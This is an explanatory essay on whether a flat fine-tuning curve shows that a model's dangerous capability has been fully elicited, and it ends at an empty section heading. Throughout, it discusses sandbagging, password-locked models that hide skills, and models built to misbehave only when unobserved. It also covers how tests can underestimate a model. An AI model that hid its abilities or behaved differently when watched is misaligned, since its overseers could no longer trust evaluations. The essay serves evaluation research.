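# Testing whether fine-tuning has brought out all of a model's dangerous capability

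## What a flat fine-tuning curve is meant to prove

Dangerous-capability testing checks, usually before release, whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, the level of ability that unlocks severe harm. Under company policies, the developer must also strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches the threshold.

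A model's score on such a test depends on how hard the testers work to get a good performance out of it. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and supporting software (scaffolding), giving the model more time to work, and training it further (fine-tuning). The British government's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

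The two main kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. Both change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and can bring out skills that prompting misses. *The Elicitation Game* demonstrates this in a controlled setting. Researchers built models that hid a skill unless given a password, then tried different ways to bring it out. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task where the researchers had used a new method to make the password lock harder to bypass.

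Testers score the fine-tuned model on a held-out test, made up of tasks that were not used in training, so that memorised answers do not raise the score. They often report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k strongly affects this score. For example, a model with an independent 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

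If the testers save copies of the model during training, or repeat the training with more data, they can plot the held-out score against effort. This effort curve usually rises at first. A stretch where the score no longer clearly rises is a plateau, and a developer may want to treat it as evidence that the model has little capability left to bring out.

### From a flat line to a release decision

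In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its model can troubleshoot a hazardous laboratory procedure, and has set its threshold at 60% on a held-out set of problems. The model scores 12% before SFT, 38% after SFT on 500 worked examples, 41% after 2,000, and still 41% after 8,000.

The argument from these numbers goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer trained the model on the dangerous task itself, so refusals and unfamiliar formats no longer hold the score down.
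2. Quadrupling the data from 2,000 to 8,000 examples added nothing measurable, so more training of the same sort would add little.
3. An outsider who stole the weights, downloaded them or bought access to a fine-tuning service would train the model in much the same way.
4. The outsider would therefore also end up near 41%, well short of 60%, and the model does not need the stronger safeguards.

The graph supports step 2, at least over the range the developer tried. The conclusion also depends on step 3, which is a guess about other people's methods, and the graph provides no evidence for or against that guess.

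### Three claims that one plateau may have to support

A little notation helps to keep the possible conclusions apart. Call the full training method (data, algorithm, settings, tools and reward) a recipe, and write S(r, e) for the held-out score after spending effort e on recipe r. The developer has measured S for a single recipe, r₀, up to some effort e₀. Let δ be the largest further gain that it is willing to ignore. It might then claim any of these:

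- This recipe has run out. S(r₀, e) stays below S(r₀, e₀) + δ for every e up to a stated limit.
- Any recipe would run out here. S(r, e) stays below S(r₀, e₀) + δ whatever the recipe and whatever the effort.
- No realistic outsider would get further. S(r, e) stays below S(r₀, e₀) + δ for every combination of recipe and effort that an outsider with a given budget and given skills could manage.

Every measured point lies on the curve for r₀, so the plateau is direct evidence only for the claim that this recipe will produce no further gains. Even that claim requires some extrapolation beyond e₀ and a test precise enough to detect a gain of δ. In the invented case, an outsider might reach 60% by writing better examples, switching from SFT to RL, or letting the model consult a reference database, and this would not contradict any point on the developer's graph.

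The claim that any fine-tuning recipe would stop yielding gains is about the model itself, and testing may be unable to establish it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. In its main example, from cybersecurity, earlier tests had understated what a model could do. Project Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, and the model then exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in the test on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The improvement came from scaffolding and repeated attempts, neither of which appears on the horizontal axis of a fine-tuning curve.

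A release decision requires the claim about realistic outsiders. That claim is easier to defend than one about every possible fine-tuning recipe, because it leaves out methods that no plausible attacker could find or afford. But the developer has to support it further with a separate comparison between the testers and the attackers.

### Whether the testers can stand in for the attackers

In a risk assessment, elicitation can bound what human adversaries might do with a model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. It can also bound how the model itself might behave in deployment, for example if it deliberately performs badly in tests (sandbagging) and then meets real inputs that trigger the dangerous behaviour. Testers use much the same techniques for both, but they have to justify the results differently. They need reasons to think that training would have removed any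 sandbagging if they want to bound the model's own behaviour, whereas for human adversaries they mostly need to compare their own labour and skill with the adversaries'. Using a plateau to argue how far an outsider could get is an argument about human adversaries.

That argument holds only if the test team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A well-staffed company team is plausibly as capable as a lone attacker or a small criminal group, but it is much harder to believe that it matches a state programme with its own specialists and private data.

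Published fine-tuning methods keep improving. If the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as better methods appear and tighten its safeguards if the score rises. Once the weights are public, it can't tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, and no test team can try everything those people will try. The same 41% plateau therefore supports a much stronger safety claim for a closed model without fine-tuning access than for one with open weights.

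### How much elicitation is enough

Test teams have no natural stopping point at which they know they have done enough, so developers usually leave room for error. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers currently set a safety buffer and look for test results indicating that the model is still that far from the threshold. The buffer is measured in months or in "effective compute", which combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, similarly says that arguments that a model is unable to do harm are conservative only when the developer demonstrates a large margin, since later modifications could make a harmless system dangerous. In the invented case the margin is 19 points. Whether that is large depends on how much other recipes typically add, which can't be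 determined from the plateau.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes a more hands-on approach by reading the failures and asking whether more work would fix them. Its guidelines (2024) sort failures into three types.

| Type of failure | What it means | METR's examples | What the tester does on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A little training, better scaffolding or a bug fix would remove it on nearly any task | Ethical refusals; cut-off instructions; submitting an unchecked answer with budget to spare | Fixes it, or counts the attempt as a success |
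| "Real" | No obvious fix exists, and more elicitation may or may not help | Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept; losing track of earlier information | Lets the failure stand, after a good-faith attempt to cure it on practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for one task but may do harm on others | Reasoning so carefully that the token budget runs out | Either fixes it on the spot, or works on it in practice tasks and lets the rest stand |

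The testers iterate on a development set and run the final test only at the end. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major kinds of failure or fixed the top five and seen new kinds take their place. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that they do not expect another team to do significantly better. Ideally, another team later checks this by trying to improve on their result.

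Applying the method to a plateau means reading the attempts that still fail after the curve flattens. If many of the failing 59% in the invented case are formatting errors or half-finished answers, the developer has probably stopped too early. If the model keeps misunderstanding the chemistry, the plateau is more credible, though METR's "real" category includes failures that better tools or training might still fix.

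These guidelines have modest evidence behind them. When METR published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR also warns that the protocol may underestimate a model if fixable limitations do not appear as recognisable failures, or overestimate it if testers wrongly treat real failures as spurious. METR hoped a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, which is less than a serious attacker might spend. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities in the time it had. A few scaffolding changes had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

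*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that the field's current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### What laws and company policies ask for

The European Union comes closest to writing the outsider comparison into its rules. The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, and the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the elicitation practices of eight AI companies, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimize under-elicitation, and match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use. Examples of suitable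 methods include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding and extra computation during the test. A signatory that presents a plateau under this standard would have to explain why its fine-tuning recipe is state of the art and how its team compares with likely attackers.

The Code also asks for forecasts, but about future models. Under Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. A company could do this without estimating how much more capability an outsider could get from the model it is about to release.

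Anthropic's early testing rules included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with more general duties to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. That same month, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

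Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to show that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, and to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. But it set a much lower minimum of basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals, with no training on the dangerous task. Anthropic also committed to forecasting, informally, how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve before the next round of tests. It wanted a safety margin in case someone used its fine-tuning products, or stolen weights, to build a model that crossed a threshold, but conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

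Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, contains neither the elicitation requirement nor the forecast. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which contain its capability evaluations and its reasoning about the remaining risk. It still recommends that developers of the most dangerous models argue that attackers would gain little from stolen or modified weights. A plateau could appear in such an argument, but the policy no longer requires anyone to produce the curve or estimate what more training would add.

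*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, reports that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. One reader, who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022, commented that colleagues had assured him fine-tuning would eventually become part of the tests, and that he was surprised it was still not the norm nearly three years later. OpenAI did publish a study in 2025 that tested specially trained versions of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and train further.

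## Measuring fine-tuning effort: examples, steps, compute and trained parameters

To draw an effort curve, a developer has to choose a measure of effort for the horizontal axis. The usual choices are the number of training examples, optimisation steps (updates to the weights), compute used and the number of parameters trained. The score can stop rising as one of these increases, even though increasing another would still raise it.

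Suppose a team has 200 expert-written answers and trains on them in batches of 20, so that one pass over the data takes ten steps. The score rises for ten passes and then stays level until the team stops after forty. Plotted against steps or compute, the score is flat from step 100 to step 400. But the team used the same 200 answers throughout, so the plateau doesn't show what new answers would add. To find out, the team could train on 400 answers for five passes, which takes the same 100 steps.

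| Axis | What it measures | What the tester should hold fixed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Use of scarce expert data | Source and quality of the data; tuning procedure | Length and content of each example; number of passes |
| Steps | How long the optimiser has run | Dataset, batch size, learning-rate schedule | How much data goes into each step, and whether it is new |
| Compute | Machine cost | Model and training algorithm | Labour, graders, failed runs |
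| Trained parameters | How much of the model may change | Data, steps and algorithm | Nearly everything an attacker pays for |

### What a count of examples or steps leaves out

Counting examples makes sense when expert knowledge is scarce, but two datasets of the same size can carry very different amounts of information. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, covers experiments on password-locked models like those in *The Elicitation Game*. Eight worked examples from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required somewhat more examples because each one provides essentially one token (a word fragment that models read and write) of information.

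The same number of examples can also have different effects on different models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why so few examples can suffice. If a model already contains a few candidate rules for a task, one well-chosen example may rule out all but the correct one.

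The score also does not necessarily rise steadily with more examples. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well five Llama models answered factual questions from memory after SFT. To their surprise, models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than others in the comparison.

Training steps are easy to log but harder to interpret, because the amount of data in each step depends on the batch size. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train models on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, for three passes with four attempts per problem and a batch size of 64. That comes to about 350 steps if each batch contains 64 problems, or about 1,400 if it contains 64 attempts.

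Training for more steps on a fixed dataset also repeats the data more, which can make the model worse. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that the prediction error of small language models rose when training repeated the same data many times. Control runs suggested that the longer schedule alone did not explain the rise, but they could not separate the effect of repetition from that of changes in the mix of data. The paper studied pretraining, the initial training of a model on general text, so repetition may start to hurt at a different point in fine-tuning.

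### Counting compute

A common rule of thumb is that running a model forward takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights and takes about 4 more. SFT on D tokens with a model of N parameters therefore takes about 6ND operations. In RL, the model also generates its own attempts, or rollouts, before training on them, which brings the total to about 8ND.

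For a 7-billion-parameter model, two plausible runs compare as follows:

- SFT on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, for 3 passes, processes 1.5 million tokens. The cost is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.
- RL for 1,000 steps, with 1,024 rollouts of 4,000 tokens at each step, processes about 4.1 billion tokens. The cost is 8 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

The RL run uses about 3,600 times as much compute, almost entirely because it processes about 2,700 times as many tokens. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the SFT run would take under three minutes and the RL run about 160 hours. The real gap would probably be wider, since chips tend to run less efficiently when a model is generating text.

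These figures assume a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, and training that updates all of them. They also assume that every rollout runs to full length and is used for one update, that the 4,000 tokens include the prompt, and that grading takes no compute. They leave out the extra compute for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That extra compute grows with the length of the text. Some RL recipes also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. This normally requires running a frozen copy alongside it, which raises the 8 to about 10.

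SFT can take less compute with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The backward pass skips the gradients for the frozen weights, so the factor of 6 falls to about 4. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing research by the company Thinking Machines Lab, likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

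Measuring effort only in compute leaves out labour. If each of the 1,000 examples takes an expert an hour to write, the dataset takes about six months of full-time work, compared with three minutes of chip time. RL can avoid much of that writing but requires problems whose answers can be graded reliably. A developer could convert everything into money, but the total would depend on local wages and chip prices, and the cost would be different for an outsider who already has the expertise.

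An SFT plateau may also span only a small range of compute. Training this model on 8,000 such examples for three passes takes 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1/450 of the compute used in the RL run.

### Counting trained parameters

LoRA lets a tester choose how many parameters to train. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the updated matrix is W + AB, where A has r columns, B has r rows, and r is called the rank. Training all of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 16.8 million numbers, whereas a rank-1 update adjusts 8,192. Morris and colleagues reduced the count much further with TinyLoRA, which trains a short list of numbers, as few as one, that control fixed random changes throughout the model.

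Their results show how strongly this axis depends on the training algorithm. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, started at 76% on GSM8K:

| Parameters trained | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In the SFT column, training nine times as many parameters added only one point, but the model still had room to improve. RL did much better with the same 120 parameters, and SFT itself worked best with updates of at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained with SFT has to store irrelevant details of the example answers along with the useful ones, while the reward in RL singles out what matters. For their own measure of learning, Donoway and colleagues similarly recommend that comparisons either hold the algorithm fixed or vary it deliberately.

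Training too few parameters can also limit the gain from more data. Baseten, a company that sells model-training tools, trained models on 1,000 to 30,000 examples and found that most LoRA ranks matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, but ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), which trained randomly chosen weights, found that full fine-tuning did comparatively better on larger datasets. If performance levels off as examples are added, the adapter (the set of added matrices) may therefore be too small.

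Someone who trains only 13 parameters still has to run the whole model forward and backward and, in RL, generate every rollout, so training fewer parameters does not reduce an attack's compute proportionally. Parameter counts are more useful for studying how easily training can bring out a skill than for estimating an outsider's budget.

### Designing a sweep

In the previous section's invented case, the developer measured its model after training on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples. A fuller sweep would use six dataset sizes, doubling from 250 to 8,000. Each subset should contain all the examples in the smaller ones. Otherwise, a difference between results at neighbouring sizes might come from which examples were drawn rather than how many.

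*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) used this design to train probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal state. It held out a fixed set of 1,000 questions for testing and trained on nested subsets of the rest. When a later study extended the training set to 45,249 questions, it first removed any that reworded a test question. The same precaution matters in dangerous-capability testing, where experts may write many variations on a few laboratory problems.

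The developer should retune the hyperparameters at each size. These are the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Settings that suit 250 examples may undertrain a model on 8,000, which would flatten the curve because of the settings rather than the model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) examines how the best learning rate and batch size change with the model and the data. The best learning rate can also change with the number of trained parameters, so Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the one with the best average over three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the score varies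 by chance.

This tuning requires a validation set, separate from the training data and the final test, which the developer uses to choose settings and decide when to stop each run. If the developer instead picks the best of fifteen runs by final test score, some of the apparent gain will be luck. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models, used the same validation text for preliminary tuning and final comparisons, so it describes its findings as development results. It also cautions that its two seeds per configuration give little information about the full spread of outcomes.

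Six sizes, five learning rates and three seeds make 90 runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, with three passes per run, they would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a fifteenth of the single RL run. A thorough SFT sweep is therefore practical for a large developer, at least in machine time. A comparable RL sweep takes far more compute, so developers may be tempted to draw the curve from checkpoints of one long run.

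### How a falling learning rate can flatten a curve

Checkpoints from one run are not equivalent to separate runs of different lengths. Many recipes start with a high learning rate and lower it almost to zero by the end. Under a common schedule called cosine decay, the rate after a fraction x of the run is

η(x) = η₀ (1 + cos πx) / 2,

where η₀ is the peak rate. The rate is half its peak at the midpoint and only 2.4% of it when nine-tenths of the run is over. If one adds up the learning rates of all the steps, the last tenth of the run contributes about 0.16% of the total. The weights barely move there, so the score will tend to level off even if the model could still learn a great deal from the data.

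The learning rate schedule can also distort the middle of the curve. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model by letting it settle. A checkpoint from halfway through a run has not had this benefit, so it may score worse than a complete run of half the length. The curve can then rise late in the run, as the rate falls, and flatten at the end, both largely because of the schedule.

Separate complete runs avoid this problem because each has its own full schedule. The developer can also restart from the last checkpoint at a higher learning rate and see whether the score changes, although it may dip at first. Another option is a schedule that does not depend on run length. The Kempner Institute's *Anytime Pretraining* notes that cosine decay requires the developer to fix the length in advance. In its pretraining experiments, constant learning rates with weights averaged over time reached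 a final loss comparable to that of well-tuned cosine schedules. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* also used a constant rate, chosen separately for each condition, to compare LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Suppose each doubling of the data adds 3 points to the score. Going from 250 to 500 examples then gains 12 points per thousand examples, while going from 4,000 to 8,000 gains only 0.75 per thousand. The curve appears to flatten on a linear axis, but it is a straight line with no plateau on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width. Baseten reported that scores in its own runs rose log-linearly between 1,000 and 30,000 examples.

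A logarithmic axis can also mislead if the measured points lie close together. Going from 7,000 to 8,000 examples is a fifth of a doubling, so a model that gains 3 points per doubling would improve by about 0.6 points, too little for most tests to detect. For a release decision, the developer can state the gain per doubling and compare it with the number of doublings an outsider could add. An attacker with ten times the data has 3.3 more doublings and would gain about 10 points if the trend continues. In the invented case, the score rose by 1.5 points per doubling between 500 and 2,000 examples and not at all over the next two doublings, so the end of the curve looks flat on either kind of axis.

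### Two studies that limit how many parameters training can change

In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues put trained parameters on the horizontal axis and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning each number recovered. If S₀ is the score of the pretrained model, Sₖ the score after training k parameters and S_full the score after training all of them, the share recovered is

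(Sₖ − S₀) / (S_full − S₀).

Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed, because a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

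The rise may sometimes be more abrupt. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) fine-tuned a very small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews and found a sharp transition at roughly 1,800 to 2,600 trained dimensions. It tested only one language model on one task and warns against generalising to large models.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, adapted the idea to find behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They train a random fraction p of the trainable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, while another language model grades the responses. They then divide the grade by the grade reached when all the trainable parameters can change (p = 1). If the model already has the behaviour,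 its grade with a small p should be close to its grade at p = 1.

That ratio is hard to interpret alone, because some behaviours are easy to teach to any model. Kane and colleagues therefore repeated the training on control models thought to lack the behaviour, or trained the same model on control datasets of unrelated behaviours. In one test they built five models that misbehaved, for example by leaving out safety warnings, only when told that nobody would review their responses. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their controls, but limited training succeeded, and for most behaviours the difference was greatest when 3–10% of parameters were trained. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open-weight model, training 5% of the adapter gave a ratio of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for two control behaviours, angrily lashing out and recommending hard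 drugs.

These comparisons are good evidence that the method can find a difference in favourable conditions, but Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The fraction required also varied between comparisons. For signs of emotional distress in Google's Gemma 3, they report 15–25% in one and 5% in another. In the larger models, even p = 1 means training only the full LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

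Both studies measure success relative to a full fine-tuning result, and neither ratio can be used to tell whether that result was near the model's best. In the invented case, SFT on 500 examples raised the score from 12% to 38%, and SFT on 8,000 raised it to 41%. The smaller run therefore recovered 26 of the larger run's 29 points, or 90% of the gap. If a better recipe could reach 60%, the same 38% score would represent only 54% of the gap. Results in the 2025 study also level off near 100% partly because full fine-tuning is defined as 100%, whatever its actual score.

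*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* found this problem with a different method. With about 2,000 training examples, its best techniques recovered most of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The result did not hold with about 30,000 examples, because fine-tuning on correct labels improved more than the other techniques did.

Full fine-tuning does not always give the highest score on a given test. In Morris and colleagues' study, training 196 parameters of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 92.2% on GSM8K, against 91.7% for full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning scored higher on average across six tests. The full fine-tuning scores came from another team's paper, so differences between the two teams' training runs may account for some of the gap. A developer using such a ratio in a safety argument would first have to run a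 separate sweep of data, steps and learning rates for full fine-tuning.

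## The early rise: bringing out an existing skill or teaching a new one

In many effort curves, most of the rise comes within the first few examples. In the invented case, 500 worked examples took the model from 12% to 38%, and the next 7,500 added only three points. The first 500 probably changed how the model used what it had already learned in pretraining, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it much laboratory science.

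Several such changes can happen quickly. The model may stop refusing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites multiple studies in which a little fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. The model may also learn the answer format that the grader expects, or learn which of its existing skills the task calls for, such as diagnosing a failed procedure instead of reciting the textbook method.

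Changes like these can account for a large rise. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model refuses 60% of the questions and scores 30% on the rest, which gives 12% overall. If training removes the refusals, and the refused questions are no harder than the others, the score rises to 30%. If the grader had also been missing a fifth of the correct answers because of their layout, fixing the format brings the score to about 38%. Training can therefore produce the score the developer saw after 500 examples without adding any knowledge of chemistry. A developer can check for this by counting refusals and unreadable answers separately at each point on the curve.

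Researchers on this subject use "elicitation" more narrowly than safety testers do, to mean bringing out a skill the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. Teaching usually takes far more data, so an effort curve can have two rises with a flat stretch between them. The developer's plateau from 2,000 to 8,000 examples might come after elicitation has finished but before teaching has properly begun.

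Either process could give an outsider a dangerous model. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, but that the amount of information needed to teach a missing one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can measure another way. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models. For most tasks, they first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to do the task well. They then trained another copy of the original model to imitate this strong model when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password was an innocuous sentence about the problem being special, which they placed before and after the question. In 80% of the weak model's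 examples, they inserted a wrong password so that the copy would learn to respond only to the right one.

They locked models on four realistic tasks, then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. The table shows each task's set-up and the results of SFT on good demonstrations.

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model it imitated | Good demonstrations | Result of SFT |
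|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining why a program is wrong (code critiques) | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques written by GPT-4 | Well below the score with the password |
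| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Close to the score with the password |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because its single-letter answers are less informative and easier to memorise.

Although one demonstration is very little data, the researchers tried training on it for 256, 512 and 1,024 passes. As they added examples, they reduced the number of passes in proportion, up to 256 examples, and beyond that they tried one, two and four passes. A curve plotted against the number of examples therefore rises sharply at the first point, even though the model may have needed hundreds of repetitions to get there.

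Each result is an average over only three seeds, with the standard error as the margin. For each number of demonstrations, the researchers chose the number of passes that gave the best average test score, which probably inflates the results a little. Neither the small number of seeds nor this selection seems enough to explain how much a few demonstrations recovered.

### Checking a plateau against a known ceiling

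In ordinary testing, a developer whose curve flattens has no independent way to check whether the model can do better. Greenblatt and colleagues could check by adding the password to the prompt, so their experiments test whether a plateau means that fine-tuning has brought out all of the model's capability. For the hidden skill, that inference is correct if the curve flattens at the score the model gets with the password and wrong if it flattens lower, however smooth the curve looks.

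It was correct for code, mathematics and MMLU when the demonstrations were good. It failed when the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations. The locked models outperformed Llama-7B, probably because its mistakes were hard to imitate fully. But they often scored far lower than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers added. A developer with only this curve would have seen an early rise and then a stable plateau, and would have underestimated the model.

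According to Greenblatt and colleagues, in a published safety test, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to test for skills related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that their Llama-7B result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test, because the newer model may learn to answer at close to the older one's level.

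Code critiques are a more awkward case, because the demonstrations were good and the curve still levelled off too low. The researchers had trained the strong model for this task with RL, which produced better critiques than SFT on the reference critiques did. When they instead trained the locked model on the strong model's critiques, it came very close to the known ceiling. The locked model still had the skill, and ordinary SFT could bring it out, given demonstrations the model could imitate well. A developer testing a new model can't easily get such demonstrations, because they would have to come from a version of the model that already shows the skill.

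The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers used an automatic grader, a method they describe as imperfect. It accepted a critique if its numerical representation was close enough to that of the reference critique, and the researchers set the cut-off using 50 hand-labelled critiques.

The score with the password is also an upper limit only on the skill that the researchers hid. More training could raise a model's score above that limit by teaching it something new, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that locked models are not meant to measure such gains. Their successful experiments show that SFT can recover a hidden skill, but not how much an outsider could add to it.

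### Training without good demonstrations

In dangerous-capability testing, good demonstrations may be scarce or nonexistent, particularly if the model is better at the task than the available experts. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried RL, which requires only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model produced 640 attempts per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. They did this for 50 rounds.

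Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, but only where the locked model already got enough answers right without the password. Pythia-1B is very bad at the MATH problems, so a model locked to imitate it rarely produced a correct solution for RL to reinforce, and its score improved less. Models locked to produce random text generally did not improve. Running SFT on a few mediocre answers first often let RL reach a high score in fewer steps. A flat RL curve can therefore mean that the model has the skill but never happened to use it during training.

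Gaps in the demonstrations reduced recovery less than low quality did. When the researchers trained on 512 demonstrations from only one area of mathematics, performance recovered in the other areas too, even in models with a different password for each area. Recovery on MMLU varied more by subject. These results are encouraging for testers who can write examples for only some parts of a hazardous task.

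### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

A password-locked model may be unusually easy to unlock. The researchers added the lock by fine-tuning, and earlier work suggests that fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. To test this, they trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others received it afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, though the total was still small.

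A harder objection is that the hidden skill in these experiments may be unusually easy to bring out. In most of them, the strong model was specially trained for the task, and the locked model learned to imitate it directly. A skill that an ordinary model picked up in passing from its pretraining text may be much less prominent. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this, and say that their results are less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. The one-demonstration result is therefore best read as showing how fast an early rise can be in favourable conditions, and a developer can't assume that a few hundred examples have brought out everything its own model knows.

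*The Elicitation Game* used locks that were harder to remove, adapted from circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted answers. It tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, in which testers push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Steering failed even on the multiple-choice questions, where prompting was enough, and only fine-tuning overcame the new lock on code. Combining techniques worked better than using one alone.

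The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access. But their comparison is only weak evidence about plateaus, because fine-tuning can outperform prompting and steering without bringing out the model's full capability.

### Counting the bits a model learns

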